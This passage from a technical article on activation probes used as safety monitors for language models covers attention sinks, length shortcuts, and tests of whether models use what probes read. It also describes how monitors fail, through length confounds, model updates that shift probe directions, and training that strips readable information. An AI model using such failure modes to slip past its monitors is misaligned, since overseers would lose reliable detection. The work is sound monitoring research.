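If harmful training texts have about 50 tokens and harmless ones about 500, the probe can separate them by length alone. Let w be the unit vector in the direction of c. The sink then adds about 20 to the score of each harmful text and about 2 to the score of each harmless one. If the other tokens add little along this direction, a threshold of 11 classifies every text correctly. The AUROC is 1, but the probe would flag any text with fewer than 91 tokens, including harmless texts such as a short recipe.

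Matching the lengths of the two classes in the training data removes this shortcut, but the scores can still shift when the monitor processes texts of other lengths. Suppose the cosine similarity between w and c is only 0.05, so that w·c = 50. The sink adds 1 to the score of a text with 50 tokens and 0.1 to that of one with 500. A threshold set on the short texts is then 0.9 too high for the long ones. This error is harmless if the average scores of the two classes are 10 apart, but not if they are 2 apart.

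These figures are calculated, not measured on a trained probe, and the size of the leak in practice depends on the model. With the norms reported for Llama-3.2-3B, the sink would contribute a vector of norm about 12 to the mean of 50 tokens, where a typical token has a norm of about 42. Other models have first tokens with much more extreme norms. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report BOS norms that rise by factors of 1,000 to 10,000.

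Leaving out the first token removes only part of the leak if a fixed system prompt follows it. In the earlier Llama prompt, the first 15 tokens are the same for every request. With norms of 20, the 14 tokens after BOS could together contribute up to 280/n to the mean, compared with 1,000/n from the sink. Bajwa and Poesio avoid both contributions by excluding all template tokens. A mean over reply tokens alone also avoids this form of the leak, because it includes neither the first token nor the system prompt.

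### What happens under other pooling rules

The first token has the same score, w·c + b, in every text. Suppose the probe takes the maximum over token scores, w has length 1, and the other tokens have a norm of 20. If w·c is 50, the first token always has the highest score, so every text gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. If w·c is −50, the first token never has the highest score, so the sink has no effect. The sink doesn't make the maximum depend on the text's length in either case.

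Training with the maximum discourages a high score at the sink, but training only on other tokens doesn't, because the sink never appears in the training data. This is another risk of training on last tokens and then scoring the whole prompt. A high score at BOS may have contributed to the false alarms in Doda's experiment, and scoring BOS separately would show whether it did.

Averaging over windows limits the problem to the start of the text. With a window of ten tokens, only the first window contains the sink, but the sink's contribution to that window's average has a norm of 100. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 includes half of the sink's score at the first token. In both cases, the sink may produce the highest value in every text.

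An attention probe can give the sink nearly all of the weight or almost none, depending on a small difference in the query q. Assume that q has length 1 and that q·h(t) is close to 0 for every ordinary token:

| Cosine similarity between q and the sink | q·c | Sink's weight in 50 tokens | Sink's weight in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 0.004 | 4 | 53% | 10% |
| −0.01 | −10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

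In the first row, the probe's output is nearly the same for every text. In the second, the output varies with text length, much as it does with mean pooling, because the sink's share of the weight falls as the text grows. Training should usually lead to the third row, since a constant vector can't separate the classes. But if the classes differ in length, the dependence on length in the second row lowers the training error, so training may lead there instead.

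Feature standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, doesn't remove the leak. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the sink and close to 0 elsewhere, its mean over the tokens is 20 for a 50-token text and 2 for a 500-token text. With equal numbers of both in the training set, the average is 11 and the standard deviation is 9, so the standardised values are +1 for the short texts and −1 for the long ones. The coordinate is no longer unusually large, but it still distinguishes the two lengths perfectly.

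Standardising token activations before pooling creates a different problem by shrinking the variation among ordinary tokens. In texts of 500 tokens, the single value of 1,000 raises the standard deviation of that coordinate to about 45. If ordinary tokens vary by about 1 there, they vary by only 0.02 after standardisation, which makes any information they carry in that coordinate hard for a regularised probe to use. Computing the averages and standard deviations without the sink avoids this.

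### The first token as a negative control

If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, a probe on that token should score at chance, so it is a useful negative control. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* compared the first token's activations across eight prompts with different text and found a standard deviation of exactly zero at every layer measured in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

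If the control succeeds, something is wrong with the experiment. The code may read the wrong position, or the two classes may have different first tokens. Rounding is a less obvious cause. Batch size and padding can change the order of calculations, which slightly changes the activations. If a researcher runs all the harmful texts in one batch and all the harmless ones in another, the two classes could differ by a tiny amount at BOS. Standardisation would divide that difference by an equally tiny standard deviation, making it easy for the probe to detect.

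A small sample can also produce a score above chance. The same paper trained probes to identify the topic of 64 Wikipedia passages, with four topics and chance at 0.25. At the BOS token of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 0.31, although the activation there is the same for every passage and so carries no information about the topic. With 64 passages, the standard error at chance is about 0.05, so luck could easily explain the difference. Probing the BOS token therefore gives a rough idea of how far a useless probe can stray from chance in a given set-up.

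The control works only if every prompt starts with the same token. Qwen models don't add a BOS token to plain text, so the first token varies with the prompt. In two heads at layer 5 of Qwen2.5-3B, which token came first explained 91% and 86% of the variance in a summary of the head's output. If harmful prompts tend to start with "How" and harmless ones with "What", a probe on the first token could score above chance without any error in the code. A chat template that starts every prompt with the same control token fixes this problem.

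Shi and colleagues seem to contradict this finding about Qwen. They found that after layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs, even though the model has no BOS token. But activations that point in nearly the same direction can still carry information about the input. Suppose two first-token activations share a component with a norm of 1,000, and each also has its own component with a norm of 20, perpendicular to the other's. Their cosine similarity is 0.9996, but a linear probe that ignores the shared component can easily tell them apart. A cosine similarity close to 1 is therefore not enough to treat a position as a negative control, because its activations have to be identical across inputs apart from rounding.

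### Whether other sinks carry content

Sinks later in the text can depend on what comes before them. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can become sinks in much the same way as the first token. In early layers, many heads at such a token attend mostly to the token itself, so its activation develops almost as if nothing came before it. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes another kind in 11 model families. These secondary sinks arise mainly in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and receive less attention than BOS.

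Whether sinks carry content is disputed. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* concludes that they don't. At three layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the most-attended position received at least 94% of some head's attention, and topic accuracy there was 0.219, slightly below chance. In Mistral, the positions with the best topic accuracy (0.395 to 0.415) received less than 1% of the attention.

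The result for the first token is what we would expect from the causal mask. Luck probably accounts for part of its difference from the best positions, because the paper chose those positions for scoring highest among many positions and layers, using only 64 passages. The paper also tested only one property, topic. It therefore provides little evidence about sinks at full stops or line breaks.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that these later sinks help the model organise a text through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". A sink attracts the attention of a group of later tokens. The head then adds nearly the same vector, the tag, to each of them. The tag remains in the residual stream, where deeper layers can use it to select the group.

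In Zhang and colleagues' simplest example, a two-layer model must average only the numbers that come after a separator in a list. In the first layer, each number after the separator attends to it and receives a tag. The second layer attends only to tagged tokens and averages their values. The researchers prove that this solves the task when the tag is very large.

They found a similar pattern in Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and tokens formed groups based on which sink they had attended to. The groups were still visible in the residual stream at layer 17. The evidence is plots of individual prompts, which show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. The final version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, reports that probes could read meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement was true.

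This doesn't contradict the finding about topics, because the tags are on the tokens that attended to the sink, and a probe at the sink could miss them. The first-token result also concerns a sink that is the same in every prompt, while *Attention Sinks* says punctuation sinks depend on the prompt.

For a probe, tags can be either a signal or a confounder. If 100 of 500 tokens carry the same tag, the mean contains that tag at one fifth of its strength, and adding more tagged and untagged tokens in the same proportion doesn't reduce it. A probe for truth might benefit from the tag. But a tag might also mark the text after a line break, and a probe could then learn the layout of the training data. Testing the probe on texts with different punctuation and line breaks would help distinguish a useful signal from a confounder.

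How strongly a model attends to its sinks may also be informative, even if the sinks themselves are not. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* uses the attention that sinks receive to detect false statements. Its classifier relies most on sinks from which attention heads read large vectors. A head that attends to such a sink changes the residual stream rather than simply switching off.

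### Making the first token collect content

The first token lacks content because of the causal mask, and changing the mask can add content. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade et al., 2026) lets BOS attend to the whole prompt at one layer while the model processes the prompt. Every other token keeps its usual mask, and the model's weights don't change. At that layer, the attention output at BOS changes from a fixed vector to a weighted average over all the prompt's tokens. In later layers, tokens that attend to BOS receive this information.

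To test whether BOS now reflected the prompt, the researchers compared each prompt's BOS activation with the average activation of the other tokens in each of 500 prompts. They counted how often the closest match came from the same prompt. At the best layer, this happened for about 68% of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

The change also made BOS less of a sink, cutting its share of attention by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In Llama, average accuracy on four text benchmarks was 60.9%, compared with 57.3% for the best alternative method, so the size of the change in attention doesn't predict the benefit. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data to choose and the rest to test.

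This method makes the first token a possible site for a probe that needs the whole prompt, so the token can no longer serve as a negative control. The retrieval test shows that BOS identifies the prompt, but not that a linear probe could read a particular property from it, such as harmfulness. The method also changes the activations of later tokens, so probes trained on the unmodified model would need retesting.

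### Why the problem differs between architectures

Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but Sun and colleagues showed that they can be separated. They trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters, changing one feature of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio measures how common first-token sinks are among the attention heads:

| Model | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
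|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and MLP step | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current activation | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate for each channel, computed from the current activation | 4.5% | 202 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 41.3% | 1,884 |
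| Standard design, trained to predict only tokens at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

All of these models predicted text about equally well. For mean pooling, the last column matters more than the sink ratio, because the leak depends on the size of the activation. The model with the bounded function has the most sinks, but its largest activation is 25 times smaller than in the standard design. The model in the last row has far fewer sinks and an activation ten times larger. Judging either model by its attention patterns alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

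A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. If the gate depends on the current activation, the model can switch a head off when it isn't useful, without sending its attention to a sink. A fixed gate can't respond to the text, and sinks remained common in models with fixed gates. This is good evidence that sinks substitute for gates.

A learned sink parameter solves the same problem inside the softmax. It adds a learned number b to the calculation, as if there were one more token with nothing to read:

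a(j) = exp(z(j)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(z(k)))

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1. In the earlier example with 500 irrelevant tokens, setting b to 10 would reduce their combined weight to about 2%, with no need for any token to become a sink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a parameter of this kind. The parameter removes one reason to develop a sink at the first token, but that token may still have an unusually large norm, because sinks and massive activations can occur separately.

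*Attention Sinks* found that sinks were just as common in models that normalise queries and keys, so not every recent change to attention affects them. A model's name and the age of its design are therefore poor guides to whether mean pooling is safe.

### How to check a probe for sinks

A few checks can show whether a sink affects a probe, and most of them need no new runs of the model if the activations are already stored:

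1. Plot the norm of each token's activation by position, at every layer the probe might read. About 50 texts of different lengths are enough to start with. A token with ten times the median norm contributes as much to a mean as ten ordinary tokens that point in the same direction.
2. Exclude BOS and refit the probe. Find it by its token identity, because its position can change: when software pads short texts on the left, the first position in the array holds padding and BOS comes later. Some set-ups also add a second BOS token to a prompt that already has one.
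3. Look for other sinks at full stops, commas and line breaks. Check both the norm and the attention received, because either can be high without the other. Don't remove these tokens automatically, since they may carry information about the preceding sentence. Compare the probe's results with and without them.
4. Measure how well length alone predicts the label. Rank the texts by number of tokens and compute the AUROC, reversing the order if it is below 0.5. If length gives 0.90 and the probe gives 0.92, the probe may have learned little else. Test it again on pairs of harmful and harmless texts of equal length.
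5. For a linear probe on the mean, compute (w·c)/n for each text. This is exactly what the sink adds to the score. If it varies as much between texts as the rest of the score does, length has a large influence on the result.
6. Divide each token's activation by its own norm before pooling, and refit the probe. The sink then has the same norm as any other token, so in a text of 50 tokens its contribution is one fiftieth of a typical token's norm. This reduces the leak without requiring a list of sinks, but it also discards any information in the norms of ordinary tokens. If the score falls after this step but not after excluding BOS, the probe was probably using those norms or another sink.

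## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass all of these checks and still read something the model never uses. Testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the activations where the probe reads.

### Three ways to change an activation

Mean ablation replaces h, the activation at the probe's layer and token, with an average over many prompts. Patching replaces h with the activation from another prompt. Steering adds the probe's direction to h, giving h + λŵ, where ŵ is that direction scaled to length 1 and λ sets the strength.

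| Intervention | What a change in behaviour shows | What no change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | The model needed something at this site, though perhaps not the property the probe reads | The model can manage without this site at this layer, perhaps because it has the information elsewhere |
| Patching | The site holds enough to carry some of the other prompt's behaviour across | Later layers ignore the difference between the two prompts at this site, or other positions outweigh it |
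| Steering | A push along the direction is enough to alter behaviour, whether or not the model normally relies on it | The push was too weak or came too late, or the model doesn't use the direction |

Mean ablation and patching replace everything at the site, including information the probe doesn't read. A narrower ablation removes only the probe's direction:

h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The probe then gives every text the same score, b. Steering is just as specific to the direction, but it can change a reply without changing the property of interest, as the reply-inversion test showed for refusal.

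Even the probe's direction may combine features that the model uses with others that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate components, to split a true/false probe into features. Ablating features chosen partly for how they activate flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for the features best aligned with the probe's weights.

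### Why a negative result is hard to interpret

In the earlier toy example, layer 20 copies the letter M from token 3 to token 10. Ablating token 3 at layer 15 would change the answer, but ablating it at layer 22 would not, because the letter has already been copied. A researcher who tested only layer 22 would wrongly conclude that the model never used token 3. An ablation therefore has to cover several layers, including some before the information moves.

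Backup routes cause a similar problem. If two positions hold the same information and the model can read it from either, ablating one at a time has no effect. Only ablating both reveals that the model depends on the information.

Later layers can also undo an edit. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at one layer changed the activations there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering over a range of layers did affect the output.

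A positive result can also mislead if the replacement is a value the model never normally produces. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, note that both zeros and averages can have this problem, and describe patching from an altered prompt as a common alternative. A patched activation comes from a real run, but editing only part of an activation can still create unnatural combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this even for patches along a single average direction. Such edits may also work through a normally dormant pathway, although *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers dispute how often this happens.

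One safeguard is to measure how unusual the edited activation is. The library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average relative to normal variation, and flags values above 2 by default. Gemma 3 27B's activations have 5,376 coordinates, so the plain formula would give even ordinary activations a distance of about 73, the square root of 5,376. It is safer to set the cut-off from ordinary activations that were not used to estimate the average.

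### Ablating five positions in an error-detection task

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, ran ablation and patching experiments on the same five positions. They gave Gemma 3 27B (62 layers) a trivia question, the answer it had given earlier, a newline, and then an instruction to judge that answer with a single letter, Y or N.

They measured error detection with

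d′ = z(share of right answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, and its d′ was 1.67 on the full dataset. On the 1,000 trials used for the interventions, it was about 1.2.

For the ablation, the researchers replaced the activation at one position and layer with an average over 200 other trials. They took 50 trials from each combination of right or wrong answer and Y or N, so the average was balanced between the two verdicts. They tested 1,000 trials for every layer and position. For the patching, they first replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages, which cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activation at one position and layer.

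| Position | d′ after ablation (1.20 without it) | Highest d′ after restoring (0.09 without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | −0.14 at layer 0, −0.21 at layer 22, 0.44 at layer 25, 1.26 at layer 30 | 1.23, at layer 15 |
| Newline after the answer | within 0.062 of normal at every layer | 0.89, at layer 30 |
| Next token after the newline | within 0.03 of normal at every layer | no recovery |
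| Ninth token after the newline | within 0.03 of normal at every layer | no recovery |
| Last prompt token | normal in early and middle layers, 0.0 at layers 40–60 | 1.25, at layer 35 |

Two positions were necessary: the last answer token in the early to middle layers, and the last prompt token at layers 40 to 60. Neither result is strong evidence about an error signal. The model produces its Y or N from the last prompt token, so putting the same vector there in late layers would ruin almost any task. The last answer token holds the answer itself, so averaging it removes what the model is supposed to check, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge.

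Ablating the newline alone had no effect, even though a linear probe there at layer 30 predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986 and restoring the newline recovered about 74% of the lost error detection. Ablating it had no effect because the newline and the last answer token carry the signal redundantly in the middle layers. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the last answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. By layer 30, ablating the newline as well caused no further loss, presumably because the information had reached later positions.

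Probes could also read the verdict at the two tokens further into the instruction, but edits there did not affect the model at any layer. Comparing probes across token positions alone would not have distinguished these two tokens from the newline. The researchers found the same main pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the newline was sufficient, the last answer token was necessary, and the two were redundant in the middle layers.

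Kumaran and colleagues caution that an averaged activation does not represent a neutral verdict, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give "mediocre". Their ablation removes what is specific to each trial, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if it were moderately confident. Some of the damage at the last answer token could occur because the average is an unnatural activation. Patching in activations from trials with the opposite verdict would help check this.

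### Reading and steering preferences

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tested whether the direction that predicts Gemma-3-27B's preferences also controls its choices. The prompt offered two tasks, and the researchers added the direction at every token of one task and subtracted it at every token of the other. At layer 23, increasing the strength from −0.06 to +0.06 of the average activation norm raised the model's chance of choosing the task with the added direction from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect of steering both.

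The probe was most accurate at the end-of-turn token at layer 32, but steering worked best on the task's words, which had given a less accurate probe. Steering on those words worked mainly at layers 17 to 26, and its effect collapsed above layer 35.

Patching shows that the end-of-turn token nevertheless matters. The researchers presented the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the end-of-turn activation from one run into the other:

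| Layer patched | Share of choices that flipped |
|---|---|
| up to 24 | almost none |
| 25–27 | rising |
| 28–34 | more than half |
| 35 | almost none |

The probe's best layer therefore falls where later layers still use this token. The preference remains readable well past layer 35, but by then changing it has no effect. The information in the token is also partly about order. When the researchers patched all layers at once, about 84% of choices flipped. This fell to about 31% when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, where the patch could only have conveyed which slot to choose.

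Removing the preference direction from every token left 98–99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23, so the model can evidently choose without it. Removing a random direction changed more choices, between 3% and 25%. A random direction in a 5,376-dimensional space should have little to do with preferences, so this result raises doubts about what the ablation measures.

These results don't clearly rank positions by steering strength. An appendix describes steering as strongest at the end-of-turn token, but the main experiments steer the task's words. A ranking also has to account for how much steering each position tolerates. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used steering factors of up to 50 for Gemma when steering the last prompt token alone, but up to 5 when steering all prompt tokens. For LLaMA, the maximums were 80 and 5.

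Readability was an even worse guide to the effect of steering in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe's correlation with measured preferences was 0.946, higher than the 0.874 at Gemma's steering layer. Yet steering moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering up to 40 times more strongly didn't help much. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar mismatch in three multimodal models. The best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of depth, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%.

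### Does a monitor need a site the model uses?

A monitor only has to separate harmful cases from harmless ones, so on one view it is enough that the property is readable on the data the monitor will process. Ben-Ami and colleagues' probe for video evidence illustrates this. Adding its direction at one site turned 101 of the model's "not enough evidence yet" responses into answers, compared with three for a control edit. Subtracting it did no more than a control edit, so they claim only that the direction is sufficient to change behaviour. Using the probe to decide when to answer still raised accuracy by up to 9.75 percentage points over a rule based on the model's confidence, with the same amount of video.

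The opposing view is that a signal the model doesn't use may be unreliable, because it may correlate with the property only in the training data or disappear when developers fine-tune the model. A signal that drives the behaviour should last as long as the behaviour does. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) supports this view. It reports that, across tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions, features with a distinctive causal role most reliably predicted correctness on unfamiliar data.

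Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, got a more mixed result. They had two models judge their own programs and trained probes to predict whether each verdict was right. One probe read the whole activation. The other read only six dimensions, chosen so that swapping them between prompts also swapped the verdict. These are the average AUROC values when the programming language stayed the same and when it changed:

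| Model | Whole activation, same language | Whole activation, new language | Six causal dimensions, same language | Six causal dimensions, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The causal dimensions helped only in Qwen3-Coder. Random sets of six dimensions did much worse there (0.48–0.61), so the benefit didn't come simply from using fewer dimensions. But the benefit disappeared when the probes had to predict whether the program was correct. Probes on dimensions that control the model's answer aren't necessarily good monitors. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the six dimensions produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but probes on them scored only 0.52–0.58 in a new language.

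A probe can also work on unfamiliar data when the model doesn't use the signal it reads. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could still read nesting depth on unfamiliar data, but ablating the directions they read had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

When a change to the model breaks a probe, the information usually remains but its direction has moved. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes and then updated the models beneath them. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases after quantization, which stores weights less precisely, and in 43% after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss. Changes in the data can have a similar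 effect. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes transferred badly between datasets but did well when trained and tested on the same one.

However, information can disappear entirely. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a training objective that made activations easier to reconstruct but removed information from them, so even newly trained probes lost accuracy.

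None of these studies directly tests the claim about sites. Duan didn't compare sites the model uses with sites it ignores, and Campos and colleagues compared dimensions at one token. On present evidence, the model's causal use of a site is a modest reason to expect a probe there to keep working. Testing the probe on changed data or an updated model is more informative.

### When to intervene before freezing a probe

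If labelled examples of the expected changes are available, it makes sense to test the probe on them first. An intervention is worth its cost in three situations:

- The developer wants to claim that the model uses the property, for example that a probe reads the assessment behind a refusal.
- Two sites read equally well, and the developer expects changes that can't be tested in advance. Causal use can then serve as a tie-breaker.
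- The developer also plans to steer the model at the site. The best layer for reading may have little effect.

The compute required depends mainly on how the behaviour is measured. Testing one edit at one site on 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 extra runs, which need little compute if the model answers with a single letter. If the behaviour is a long reply, each run also requires generating and grading the text. Finding causal dimensions requires more compute, and took several GPU hours per layer in Campos and colleagues' experiments.

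A developer can run a small test on two shortlisted sites by patching each one separately and then both together, at the probe's layer and a few earlier ones. An unrelated position can serve as a control. If nothing changes, the developer should drop the claim that the model uses the site but can keep the probe.

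## What published site comparisons found

In published comparisons, the gap between the best and worst choice of tokens ranges from less than one point of accuracy to about 0.1 in AUROC, and changing the format of the texts can reverse the ranking. Much of this variation depends on which tokens each option covers. Two pooling rules tend to give similar results when they read mostly the same tokens, and different results when one of them reads a lot of text unrelated to the label.

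### When the pool includes irrelevant text

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested detectors that judge whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Each text states a rule and then describes a case. The researchers' own probe is a single direction in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating texts. They changed one part of the design at a time and averaged the AUROC over 20 areas of regulation:

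| What changed | Option | Mean AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Last token, residual stream | 0.952 | – |
| Pooling | Mean over reply tokens | 0.932 | −0.020 |
| Pooling | Maximum | 0.885 | −0.067 |
| Pooling | Mean over all tokens | 0.853 | −0.099 |
| Component | Attention output | 0.956 | +0.004 |
| Component | MLP output | 0.951 | −0.001 |
| Class average | Median or trimmed mean | 0.951 | −0.001 |

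The mean over all tokens was significantly worse than the last token in 15 of the 20 areas. In nine areas, the mean did no better than random directions that had gone through the same search.

Other choices mattered far less on this task. The last-token probe had an AUROC between 0.948 and 0.964 in all twelve models tested, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Replacing the single direction with a small neural network raised AUROC only to 0.966. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.896, below the last-token probe but above the maximum or the mean over all tokens. Someone who had tried only mean pooling might have concluded that the activations added nothing beyond word frequencies.

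The rule is probably the main reason the mean did so badly. Deleting it from the texts left the last-token probe's AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.955, and a probe given only the rule scored 0.563. The rule's tokens therefore carry very little information about the label, but a mean over all tokens includes them. Restricting the mean to the reply tokens removed four fifths of the loss. No text was longer than 512 tokens, so dilution doesn't only affect very long inputs like the Gemini prompts.

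The attention sink at the first token may also have contributed, because a difference-of-means probe has no training step that could reduce the sink's influence. Length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of only 0.566, so the sink would mostly have added noise.

The last token also had an advantage here, because the texts end with the case. On another benchmark, typical cases were longer than the probe's token limit, so the last token it read was not the end of the case. The last-token probe scored 0.46 there.

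A probe that learns how much weight to give each token can avoid some of this dilution. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained probes to detect toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their probes combine the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers. The table gives F1 scores, which balance the share of alarms that are correct against the share of toxic prompts caught. In the last column, the probes were fitted on a different safety dataset:

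| Pooling | Trained weights (Llama) | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.2-3B, other training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean or maximum | 3,000 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 53.3 |
| One learned score per token | 100,000 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 72.9 |

The rows rank in the same order in every column, and the gap between the top and bottom rows grows from 11 to 20 points when the Llama probes are trained on data other than ToxicChat's. These figures overstate the importance of token choice because each row also changes how the probe combines layers, and the probe in the last row has about 10,000 times as many weights as the one in the first. The middle row is a fairer comparison with fixed pooling, and it gains 2 to 8 points when trained on ToxicChat's own data.

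### When the choice makes little difference

In the compliance audit, the choice of component made little difference. The attention output scored slightly higher than the residual stream in 15 of the 20 areas, but the difference was never significant. All three components evidently carry much the same signal at the last token.

A much larger experiment seems to show that the choice of tokens hardly matters either. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes for deception on Gemma 2 9B. Their training examples pair a system prompt that demands honesty or deception with the same factual statement as the reply, and the probe learns to tell which prompt came first. The researchers varied the wording of the prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated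 the analysis on a larger model:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

This is consistent with the compliance audit, because the share of variance a choice explains depends on the options compared. Natarajan and colleagues compared five sets of tokens: the first five of the reply, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat template's tokens alone. Four of the five lie within the reply and overlap heavily. The system prompt comes before the reply, so every reply token can reflect the instruction to be honest or deceptive. None of the five options averaged over the full text, which was the choice that hurt results in the compliance audit.

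The audit's results show how strong this effect can be. The AUROC values for its four pooling rules have a variance of about 0.0015. If all the other choices together contributed another 0.0015, pooling would explain half of the total variance. Without the maximum and the mean over all tokens, the two remaining values, 0.952 and 0.932, have a variance of 0.0001. With the same probes and the same contribution from the other choices, pooling would then explain 6%.

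The prompt options, by contrast, differed widely. One pair contrasts the truth with a lie told to spare someone's feelings, and another contrasts real sources with invented ones. Changing the prompt therefore changes what the probe learns to detect, so the choice of prompt unsurprisingly explains most of the variance.

A share of variance also has to be converted back into AUROC to show the size of an effect. If the probes' AUROC values had a standard deviation of 0.10, a share of 0.6% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.008 between token sets, and a share of 70.6% to about 0.084 between prompts. For deception probes of this kind, though not necessarily for others, choosing between two stretches of the reply deserves much less effort than choosing the training prompts.

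### When the best rule depends on the task

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, compared three pooling rules on single sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics that investors follow, known together as ESG: environmental, social and governance matters. The probes combine scores from every layer except the earliest, so the results don't depend on picking a good layer. These are cross-validated accuracies for three of the four models:

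| Model | Environmental, last | Environmental, mean | Environmental, max | Social, last | Social, mean | Social, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 94.3% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about one point, so the environmental results are a tie. On social topics, the maximum beat the last token by 1.5 to 1.9 points in all three models. It also scored higher in all three, by 0.6 to 3.4 points, with 1,000 sentences for training and 500 others for testing. The models were given the same sentences, so their results aren't fully independent, but the difference is probably real.

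Elsewhere the sites nearly tied on validation data, so the winner looks more like luck and is not necessarily the better probe. In Llama, the maximum beat the last token for governance by 0.4 points in cross-validation but lost by 0.2 points, or one sentence, on the 500 test sentences. In the fourth model, Gemma-4-31B, the mean did best on the validation data for social topics, but on the test sentences it got 89.0% right and the last token 90.4%, a difference of seven sentences.

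The ranking changed more clearly when Hazenoot and colleagues used probes to estimate how much of a text is about a topic. They built ten-sentence paragraphs with a known number of relevant sentences and calculated the rank correlation between that number and the probe's score. Across the models and topics, the correlation was 0.82–0.93 with mean pooling and 0.61–0.89 with the rule that had done best on validation data, usually the last token or the maximum. The mean suits this task because each relevant sentence adds to it, while a maximum can stop rising after the first clear example.

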